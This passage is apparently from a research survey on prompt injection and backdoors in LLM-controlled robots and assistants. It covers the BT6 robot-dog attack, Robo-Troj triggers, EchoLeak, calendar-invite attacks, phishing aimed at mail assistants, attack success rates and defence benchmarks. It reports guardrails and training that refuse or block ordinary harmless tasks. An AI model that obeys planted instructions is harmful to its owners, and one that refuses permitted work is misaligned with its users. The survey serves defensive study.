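The most recent test on a complete robot was an attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, which a team called BT6 presented in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in the United States. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the team used newer models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and reached the robot only through its ordinary camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing its software.

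In one experiment, phrases spoken nearby made the robot behave more aggressively. In another, the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read a printed code with an instruction to run up to a person and jump. The team divided the failures into three classes:

1. An outsider's instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety requirements.
2. The attacker's material displaces the operator as the source of commands.
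3. The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier.

Most of the tests above would detect only the first class, because they end when the robot makes its first wrong choice. To detect the other two, the tester has to continue the test after that choice, give the robot new orders as its operator and see whether it follows them promptly. The BT6 team used a better design for this purpose, comparing the robot's behaviour before, during and after the hostile sound. The third class is the most worrying for anyone who relies on supervision, because the operator may discover it only when trying to correct the robot.

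Antipov doesn't report the number of runs or the success rates, so the talk shows only that the attack is possible on real hardware. The BT6 team also found several conventional security flaws in the robot, and a function in its software whose name refers to attacking people. The name doesn't reveal exactly what the function does, but an owner should know about it before connecting a language model to the robot.

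### Hidden trigger words

All of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the model's training. An attacker who can influence the training may add a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular word or object. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, researchers have built robot planners that work normally until an innocent-looking command or object sets off a harmful sequence of actions. In 2025, Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University presented Robo-Troj, a backdoor in which different trigger words could set off different harmful behaviours in different kinds of robot.

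Ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal such a trigger. Suppose the trigger is one rare word, and a tester gives the robot 3,000 requests that don't contain it. The robot passes every time, so the highest plausible failure rate, from the earlier table, is 0.1%. But that limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker who knows the word could succeed on every attempt.

A tester cannot rule out a backdoor by trying every word, since the trigger might be a phrase or an object in view. The owner has to rely partly on other evidence, such as who trained the model, where the training data came from and whether anyone has altered the model since. An attacker needs much more access to plant a backdoor than to put up a sign, which probably makes this attack rarer. But a robot maker who downloads a modified model from an unknown source risks installing a backdoor that testing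 in the corridor will not reveal.

### From one robot to the next

The prompt infection that Freestone describes can also occur between robots that exchange messages in ordinary language. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. Their robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted dangerous cargo, and the attacker could speak to only one robot. Of 832 unsafe events, 320 came directly from that robot, and the other 512 (61.5%) resulted from messages that other robots had forwarded. In 86 cases, the instruction had travelled at least five steps.

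Testing one robot by itself would have missed much of the danger. GPT-5.1 got a perfect security score on harmful requests adapted from BadRobot, yet unsafe behaviour spread through its team in the warehouse. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o. All five models are out of date, but the researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it is comparable to the model in the Go2's voice system. A robot may stay in service long after its model becomes obsolete, so old results can still matter to its owner.

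Two of the paper's scores are easy to misread. "Obedience" is the share of accepted messages that the first robot carried out. It reached 1.00, but because it leaves out every message the robot refused, this doesn't mean the robot did everything the attacker wanted. "Stealthiness" is the share of all messages that the robots sent among themselves rather than received from the attacker. Robots that exchange many messages would therefore score high even if a supervisor reading the messages could spot the attack at once.

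The earlier figure, a 78% chance of at least one success in 50 exposures, assumed that the exposures were independent, which may not be true for a team of robots. Fifty robots with the same model may all respond to a notice in the same way, so the likely outcomes could be that nearly all of them obey it or none does. If they forward what they read, robots that never passed the notice may act on it too. A test of a fleet therefore has to include the messages between robots and count how many act at the same time, since ten robots blocking an emergency exit are much harder to move than one.

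## Testing an assistant that reads messages, documents and web pages

An assistant is easier to test than a robot because the test requires no physical movement. The tester can open a dummy account, fill it with invented private data, add a message with a planted instruction and ask the assistant to summarise the inbox. If any of the data leaves the account, the attack has worked. As with robots, the tester needs to pair every attack with a similar but harmless message, such as a plumber's genuine request for the customer's address.

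A malicious email can spread damage much further than a hostile notice in a corridor, which affects only the robots that pass it, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on its pre-release safety tests of the model, Anthropic warns that such an email could compromise every assistant that summarises it.

### Three conditions for harm

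Planted text can do the most damage when an assistant meets three conditions:

1. It reads content that outsiders wrote.
2. It can see private data.
3. It can send or change something.

The mail assistant that answers the plumber meets all three. It reads his message, it can search the rest of the mailbox, and it can send a reply. A hostile message could therefore make it forward the owner's bank statements to a stranger. Removing any one of the conditions limits the harm, at a price:

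| What the designer removes | What an attacker can no longer do | What remains possible | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' content | Reach the model through a message or web page | Attacks through notes that already contain a stranger's words | Summaries of mail and of the web |
| Private data | Steal the owner's information | Unwanted messages, purchases or device commands | Answers that draw on earlier mail |
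| Sending and changing | Forward mail, spend money or unlock a door | Misleading the owner with a false summary | Having the assistant do anything but report |

The second condition matters mainly for theft. An attacker doesn't need to see private data to get a door opened, so an assistant that controls a lock is dangerous with only the first and third. The third condition is easy to misjudge because a program that seems only to display answers may contact outside servers while it does so.

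Some agents have to read untrusted text to do their job. The AI Now Institute describes an attack on agents that people use to check whether outside software is safe. Text in the material being inspected could make the agent act against its user, exposing them to the danger the agent was meant to find. The designer of such an agent can only restrict what else it sees and does, using limits set outside the language model.

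### What researchers have demonstrated

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In most early examples, users typed something that overrode a developer's instructions, and usually only they saw the result. In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could reach other people's assistants by leaving instructions in material a model would later retrieve, such as a web page. Their tests included Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Few assistants could then do much beyond answering questions, but the researchers foresaw data theft, fraud and instructions that spread from one system to another.

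In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, documents and chats. An outsider could have obtained information from anything Copilot could read for an employee by sending that employee one email. The attack required no action by the user, as Cross notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), so training staff not to click on suspicious links would not have prevented it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim published, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

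In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent calendar invitations containing planted instructions to users of Google's assistant Gemini. When a user later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their calendar, it could follow those instructions. In a real flat, the researchers got the assistant to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler. In other scenarios it deleted appointments, revealed the user's location or started a video call. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical.

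The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, six months before they presented the work. Google added several protections, including filters and more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions, and said it had seen no criminal use of the method. The study is the clearest link between assistants and robots, because a sentence in a calendar caused physical objects to move. It also confirms that the second condition isn't always necessary, since opening a shutter doesn't require reading private mail.

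A third case involved an assistant that only talked to its user. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers, from the security company Blue41, transferred €0.02 to a customer's account and planted an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked for a list of recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

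A customer has more reason to believe such a message than an ordinary fraudulent email, because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real payments that an outsider wouldn't know about. The assistant didn't have to move any money, because a customer who followed the false request might give the attacker the login details needed to do so. A bank's assistant that can't send or change anything therefore still poses a serious risk, and its designer also has to consider what it may display.

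Bunq already had filters against planted instructions. They missed this one because the payment description looked harmless by itself and became dangerous only when the assistant used it in an answer. Blue41 and the bank discussed several repairs, such as passing fewer payment descriptions to the model, restricting links in its answers and watching for unusual output. They then tested the bank's changes together, and the attack no longer worked. Blue41 has an interest in the story because it sells such services, but it named the bank and published the case after the repair.

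Each of these demonstrations showed that a particular product had a flaw, which takes only one successful attack, but none measured how often an attack would succeed. *Agents of Chaos* takes the same approach in eleven case studies of agents under attack. Some of the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave them access they shouldn't have had. Case studies are good at revealing failures nobody had thought to test for, but a buyer can't learn from them whether a product fails once in ten attempts or once in a million. Fixing one flaw is also weak evidence about whether the product has others.

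### What criminals have tried

Criminals adopted the method later than researchers did, or their earlier use went undetected. In July 2025, the email security company Barracuda reported in *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious instructions for AI assistants in harmless-looking emails. According to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way by August 2026.

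On 7 October 2026, Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails written for both people and assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the person saw what looked like internal correspondence with a locked attachment and its password. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware. The assistant received a hidden instruction that could make it describe the message as genuine or urgent, so a recipient who had overlooked the email might open it on the assistant's recommendation.

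This attack, like the one on Bunq, uses the assistant to persuade its owner. It would still be possible if the assistant could summarise mail but not send it. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice was meant to add a false task to the assistant's summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might have paid the attacker.

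A second company, Sublime Security, found a similar campaign on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how criminals impersonated a cybersecurity company and sent invoices for about $88,000. The criminals wrote mainly to financial controllers, made it look as if the recipient's own chief executive or co-founder had joined the discussion, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The messages also contained hidden text for mail assistants, but were otherwise ordinary invoice fraud.

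It is unclear how common such mail is. Barracuda didn't say how widely the campaign it described had spread, and counts of hidden text can greatly overstate the number of attacks on AI. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security team searched for planted instructions by looking for one method of hiding them. Detections jumped from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, but the senders were using the method to get ordinary phishing mail past spam filters, not to target AI assistants.

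Even less is known about losses. The $88,000 was the amount billed on the invoices, which doesn't show that anyone paid it. Cross says IBM put the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million, but an average doesn't show how many breaches there were or how much was lost in total. Such estimates usually include the cost of investigation and lost business, so they don't measure how much money criminals received.

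Losses from these emails would be hard to attribute even with complete records. If an employee pays a false invoice after reading both the email and the assistant's summary, an investigator may not be able to tell which one persuaded the employee to pay. The evidence therefore shows that criminals are trying the method and that some consider it worth adding to frauds that already work, but not yet how much they have gained from it.

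### How often current assistants obey

Rates come mainly from the system cards that developers publish with new models. The most detailed figures from late 2026 are in Anthropic's 1 September card for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released its successor, Fable 5.2. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the first test below and supplied the attacking programs for the next three. Anthropic designed the browser test.

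| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Could the attacker adapt? | Successes without special safeguards | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | No, the set was fixed | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, first attacking program | 200 per scenario | Yes, it trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
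| Coding, stronger program | 200 per scenario | Yes, with longer and more varied training | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 200 per scenario | Yes, it optimised against the test cases | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 per scenario | No, testers had prepared the attacks against an older model | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

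The special safeguards inspect incoming text for planted instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions. The first row shows the percentage chance that at least one of the permitted attempts works. The other rows show the percentage of all attempts that worked, followed by the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

The same model has a rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on the test, and most of the difference comes from the attacker. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, is an even clearer example, because both coding programs attacked it in the same 40 scenarios. The first program succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the model fairly secure.

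Anthropic thinks the stronger program gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The program practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the assistant and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat 57% as a forecast. But a criminal needs only one successful attack, and the result shows that such attacks exist for nearly every coding scenario in the test.

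Fable 5.1 also has filters for requests that might help with hacking or biological weapons, and when one is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger program, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filters had therefore increased exposure to these attacks, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed.

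Those 2,826 clean results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the requests it didn't answer. The filters diverted those requests to another model, and they may have included the more effective attacks. The rate for the whole product is what matters, because the user gets whichever model answers.

A different weakness of fixed collections of attacks is that the success rate can change when the collection does. The Decoder reported that when Opus 5 came out in July, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. In the September card, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported. The figure for Claude Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The rates probably rose because the newer test was harder, not because the models had become weaker.

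On the September collection, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the test and developed it with British and American government institutes. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other models may have had some, which makes Claude's lead more impressive. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked in the original contests, because attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse.

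Cross reports that OpenAI's latest scores for GPT-6 Sol, given on 7 October 2026, were 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones. If these are shares of attempts, the model failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks and 287 times in 10,000 indirect ones. The gap confirms that malicious text in a document is a much harder problem than an openly hostile user. These scores are harder to compare with the Claude results because percentages alone don't show how many attempts an attacker had or whether the attacker could learn from failures. The Claude results show how much both can matter.

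In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agent system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). The coding results support him more than a year later, since the stronger program still beat the safeguards in 36 of 40 scenarios. The browser results are much better. Opus 5 had already resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios at its launch, and The Decoder suggested that the problem might be solved for browsers.

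It would be premature to conclude from the lack of successful attacks in the September browser test that the assistant can resist them. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them for the newer models or the safeguards. The test also made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario probably resemble one another. The result is therefore closer to 110 independent attempts without a success than to 1,100, which can't rule out a success rate of just under 3%. On the other hand, Anthropic arranged the test so that the assistant always encountered the attack, which wouldn't happen on most real web pages. Anthropic also says that every attack that worked would have done little damage.

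### From one attempt to many

Low rates grow when an attacker can try again. In the test with the collected attacks, Fable 5.1 and its substitute failed in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0007, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
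|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 15 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The result for 15 attempts agrees with the measured 1.0%. The last two results are extrapolations that assume the pattern continues. An attacker who sent three messages a day would reach 1,000 in about eleven months, and by then there would be about a 50% chance that the assistant had obeyed at least once.

Repeated attacks on an assistant are often not independent. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that is now out of date, operating a computer through the screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

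The likely reason is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in 18 scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 82. The success rate is then 18% after one attempt and still 18% after 200. The results for Opus 4.6 were somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts. The formula therefore overstates the danger to an owner whose assistant is in a resistant scenario, but in a vulnerable one the first message may be enough.

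Learning has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the two-hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who sees why earlier attempts failed may improve. Safeguards can slow such an attacker without stopping it. Against the stronger coding program, they cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the program succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. At a 12.80% success rate, an attacker needs about eight attempts on average for each success.

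When an attacker sends one message to many people, the results are also linked, because copies of one assistant, like robots that share a model, may all respond to it in the same way. At a success rate of 0.07%, simple multiplication predicts about 0.7 successful attacks among 1,000 recipients, but that average could hide a small chance that hundreds of people lose their data at once.

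## Training and filtering a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers try to lower these success rates by changing the text a model receives, how it responds to that text, or what happens to its output. Each defence can fail by letting hostile text through or by blocking harmless work.

### Marking text from outside

The simplest defence, called *spotlighting*, is to label outside text as information. The program that runs the assistant puts markers around everything a tool returns, such as the plumber's message, and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. *RAISED* (2026) describes both spotlighting and *sandwiching*, in which the program repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. Neither requires training, though sandwiching makes the input longer.

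*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested both, along with a detector that removes suspicious text, on three models. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of harmless tasks the model completed when not under attack.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% / 61.9% | 22.2% / 49.5% | 29.8% / 83.5% |
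| Marking outside text | 23.3% / 70.1% | 13.2% / 50.5% | 25.1% / 80.4% |
| Repeating the request | 14.8% / 69.1% | 11.8% / 54.6% | 16.9% / 77.3% |
| Detector | 4.1% / 39.2% | 5.3% / 34.0% | 6.3% / 37.1% |

Marking did little harm but also gave little protection on two of the three models. It worked better in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that run commands on a computer. On tasks where these agents were especially vulnerable, 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Labelling each piece of text with its origin, such as a file, cut this by 32.5 percentage points. An explicit warning about planted instructions cut it to 14.3%. The same warning raised one model's score for completing the user's task by 42.4 points but lowered another's by 16.9, so developers can't assume that it is harmless.

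*PARSE* (2026) points out that marking typically fails when the planted text resembles the rest of the document. A false account number on an invoice is information rather than an instruction, so a model that ignores all instructions between the markers may still pass the number on to whoever pays the bill.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used four ranks: the model's provider, the developer of the application, the user, and the tools. The rule starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

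Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For example, if the provider forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

To teach GPT-5 mini to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict, the researchers had a second model write conflicting messages and revise them as GPT-5 mini improved. A short program checked each response and rewarded those that followed the rule. Across 16 tests, the average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human testers, who could refine their attacks, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model. Against the trained model, they succeeded on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task.

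The training lowered scores for users' preferences from 0.46 to 0.40. The training data also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, the model learned to refuse too much, and its helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations dropped from 77% to 61%.

Models follow the ranking of instructions less reliably when the conflict is with text from a tool than when it is with a user. McCauley, Kan and Martin tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer in *IH-Benchmark* (2026). On average, the models followed the developer's rules in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar gap for a later model. A detailed warning that tool text is untrusted raised Grok 4.20's score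 from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen 3 235B at about 5%.

Models also resisted some planted instructions better than others. They refused 86.8% of instructions to disclose another customer's support ticket, but only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a document said. An assistant that refuses to leak its owner's mail may therefore still follow a planted instruction to misreport what the mail says.

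The ranking rule also has a gap because, taken literally, it lets a lower-ranking source add any instruction that doesn't conflict with one from a higher-ranking source. For example, an order to forward a message doesn't conflict with a request to summarise it. Training models to distrust all tool text is meant to close this gap, but many successful attacks still add a task to the user's own. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as necessary steps in the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack. In one set of tests in *SecPO* (2026), which describes another training method, the model also finished the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so an owner who checked only that the task was done would have missed those attacks.

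### Detecting suspicious text

A *guardrail* is a filter or second model that inspects inputs, plans or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The most common guardrail for assistants is a detector, a small model that reads each email or web page before the assistant does and scores how much it resembles a planted instruction. The program drops anything that scores above a threshold. Detectors are popular because they require no change to the assistant.

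*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents receive from their tools. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless texts in AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks. A task there involves three or four such texts on average, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks.

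Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The last three columns below show how many planted instructions each detector caught after Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. The τ-bench collection simulates customer service, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped, default threshold | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
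|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and it missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. The Horizon-Labs detector did best on both sets of agent tasks. Its training data included text from agents' tools but nothing from the three collections.

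Even a false alarm rate of 1% is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 82% of hostile messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 120 harmless messages for every hostile one it catches.

A general language model can also act as the detector, but its results depend on how the developer words the question. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings, and the share of planted instructions detected ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that detected 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection, which makes it impractical for filtering email.

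Detectors flag harmless text and miss hostile text because they react to wording. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. A detector might therefore stop a company's security bulletin about prompt injection from reaching its staff's assistants. Hostile text with no suspicious words gets through, as the payment description did at Bunq.

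### Guardrails that inspect a robot's plan

A robot's guardrail can check the request, the finished plan or each action just before the robot performs it. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails at these three stages in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026). An embodied agent is a model that controls a physical or simulated body. In this study, the body was a household robot in a simulator with 17 skills and more than 80 floor plans.

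The researchers disguised 300 harmful instructions with five published jailbreaks, including RoboPAIR and three from BadRobot. They also gave the robot 300 harmless instructions to see how much ordinary work each guardrail blocked. The planner was either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, both now out of date. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for GPT-4o. The blocking rates are for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the checking times for GPT-4o.

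| Guardrail | What it does | Attacks in which it intervened | Attacks that ended in harm | Harmless requests blocked | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 48% / 42% | | |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A trained classifier reads the request | 60% / 60% | 20% / 18% | 3% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | A classifier trained for robots reads the request | 67% / 68% | 20% / 17% | 18% | Under 1 second |
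| MADRA | Several language models debate the request | 78% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 6% | 9.7 seconds |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts safety rules to the scene, and software checks the plan against them | 18% / 7% | 24% / 24% | 3% | 7.6 seconds |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check each action | 20% / 20% | 36% / 32% | 4% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about each action | 93% / 77% | 6% / 15% | 75% | 22.8 seconds |

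Every guardrail reduced harm, but RoboSafe's lead is misleading. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 93% of attacks and 91% of harmless requests, so it hardly distinguished between them. The robot completed only 11% of its harmless tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guardrail. On the harmonic mean that Yeke and colleagues use, RoboSafe would score about 16% and Llama Guard about 74%.

The benchmark ranks Llama Guard first and RoboSafe last with both planners. The ranking averages five equally weighted measures, including speed, but a hospital would weigh an injury more heavily than a few seconds' delay. One in five attacks still ended in harm with Llama Guard in place.

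RoboGuard seldom intervened yet roughly halved the harm, which is puzzling. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to its ability to send a plan back for revision, but that explanation makes sense only if the benchmark doesn't count every revision as an intervention.

Three of the six guardrails caused serious delays. With DeepSeek-V3.2, tasks took about 5 times as long under MADRA, 15 times as long under RoboGuard and 20 times as long under RoboSafe. The timing of the check also matters, because a guardrail that reads the request can stop the robot before it moves, while one that checks each action may intervene after the robot has carried out part of the plan.

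Giving the two classifiers a camera image made them worse at catching attacks. EMBGuard missed 33% of attacks when given only the request and 64% when also given the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenes made the requests look safe. The choice of tasks may also have contributed. They came from SafeAgentBench, and *Refusals That Bend* (2026) points out that its hazards are apparent from the wording alone, as in an order to put bread on the stove and turn it on. An image would matter more if the order were only to turn on the stove and somebody had left a towel on it.

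The benchmark tested only jailbreaks. A guardrail that checks for dangerous actions can miss a planted notice that sends a robot to the wrong bed, because going to a bed does not appear dangerous.

### Testers who adapt to the defence

In many of these tests, the attacks were fixed in advance or aimed at the planner rather than the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The rate against spotlighting rose from as little as 1% to over 95%, and the rate against a model trained to ignore planted instructions rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time, somewhat less often than attacks on three other detectors.

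The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On selected scenarios, the participants together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat eight defences more than half the time.

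These testers had far more computing power than most criminals would use to attack one inbox, and some knew exactly how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that security engineers normally assume attackers know the system. As with the stronger program in Anthropic's coding tests, the resulting rates do not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

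In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the centre doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. He had noticed that many experienced web security specialists thought prompt injection and SQL injection were much the same.

If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, and a recruiter's language model obeys it, then data has acted as an instruction, just as in SQL injection. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection, but a language model doesn't itself distinguish data from instructions, and marking, training and detection only try to impose that distinction. A developer who expects an equivalent of the SQL fix may therefore trust one of these measures too much.

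David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is using. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known repair removes the risk. The model's owner can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should consider not using one if the remaining risk is too great.

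He recommends four groups of measures, which he aligns with TS 104 223, a standard for the baseline security of AI systems from the European standards body ETSI:

1. **Awareness.** Developers should learn about prompt injection, and the people responsible for the risk should know that no product removes it.
2. **Secure design.** Ordinary software should limit what the system can do. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person.
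3. **Making attacks harder.** Marking outside text can help. Lists of forbidden phrases are weak because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and buyers should distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.
4. **Monitoring.** The owner should log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed calls may be an early warning.

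He also draws a parallel with SQL injection. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software in the same way.

### What a lower rate is worth

By the NCSC's argument, current language models can't be guaranteed to ignore planted instructions, but attacks can still become less successful, and they have against newer models. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT 5.2 resisted 89.3% of planted instructions and GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found in November that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of adaptive attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had the largest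 budget. The model is still far from secure, but it did much better than most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested a year earlier, although the two studies used different tests.

A lower success rate also makes attacks more expensive. The training in *SecPO* raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which could deter someone who has to design a new attack for each victim. The increase would be less of a deterrent to a criminal who can reuse the same text, since $34.90 spread over 1,000 recipients is about 3.5 cents each.

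A model can score well for reasons other than security. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, at 3.2%, but only because a spending limit had cut its runs short. Attack success also depends on the program that runs the model. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding programs, only 22.4% still worked.

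A short test can also miss a failure that takes time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) attacked each defence for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself failed after about 250, so a tester who stopped at 200 would have judged them secure. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that fixed tests can also rank two defences in the wrong order.

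A model that resists every planted instruction in one set of tests may still follow them in another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted them all when McCauley and colleagues ran 1,824 scenarios five times each, but it often followed them in the computer-use tests that VentureBeat reported.

A good score is evidence that the whole system, as tested, resists attacks like those in the test. If two systems faced the same adaptive attacker with the same budget, a lower attack success rate is a good reason to prefer one of them, but not to give it more authority. A hospital deciding whether to let a robot open the medicine drawer should assume that a planted instruction will eventually get past the model.

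## Checking every action outside the language model

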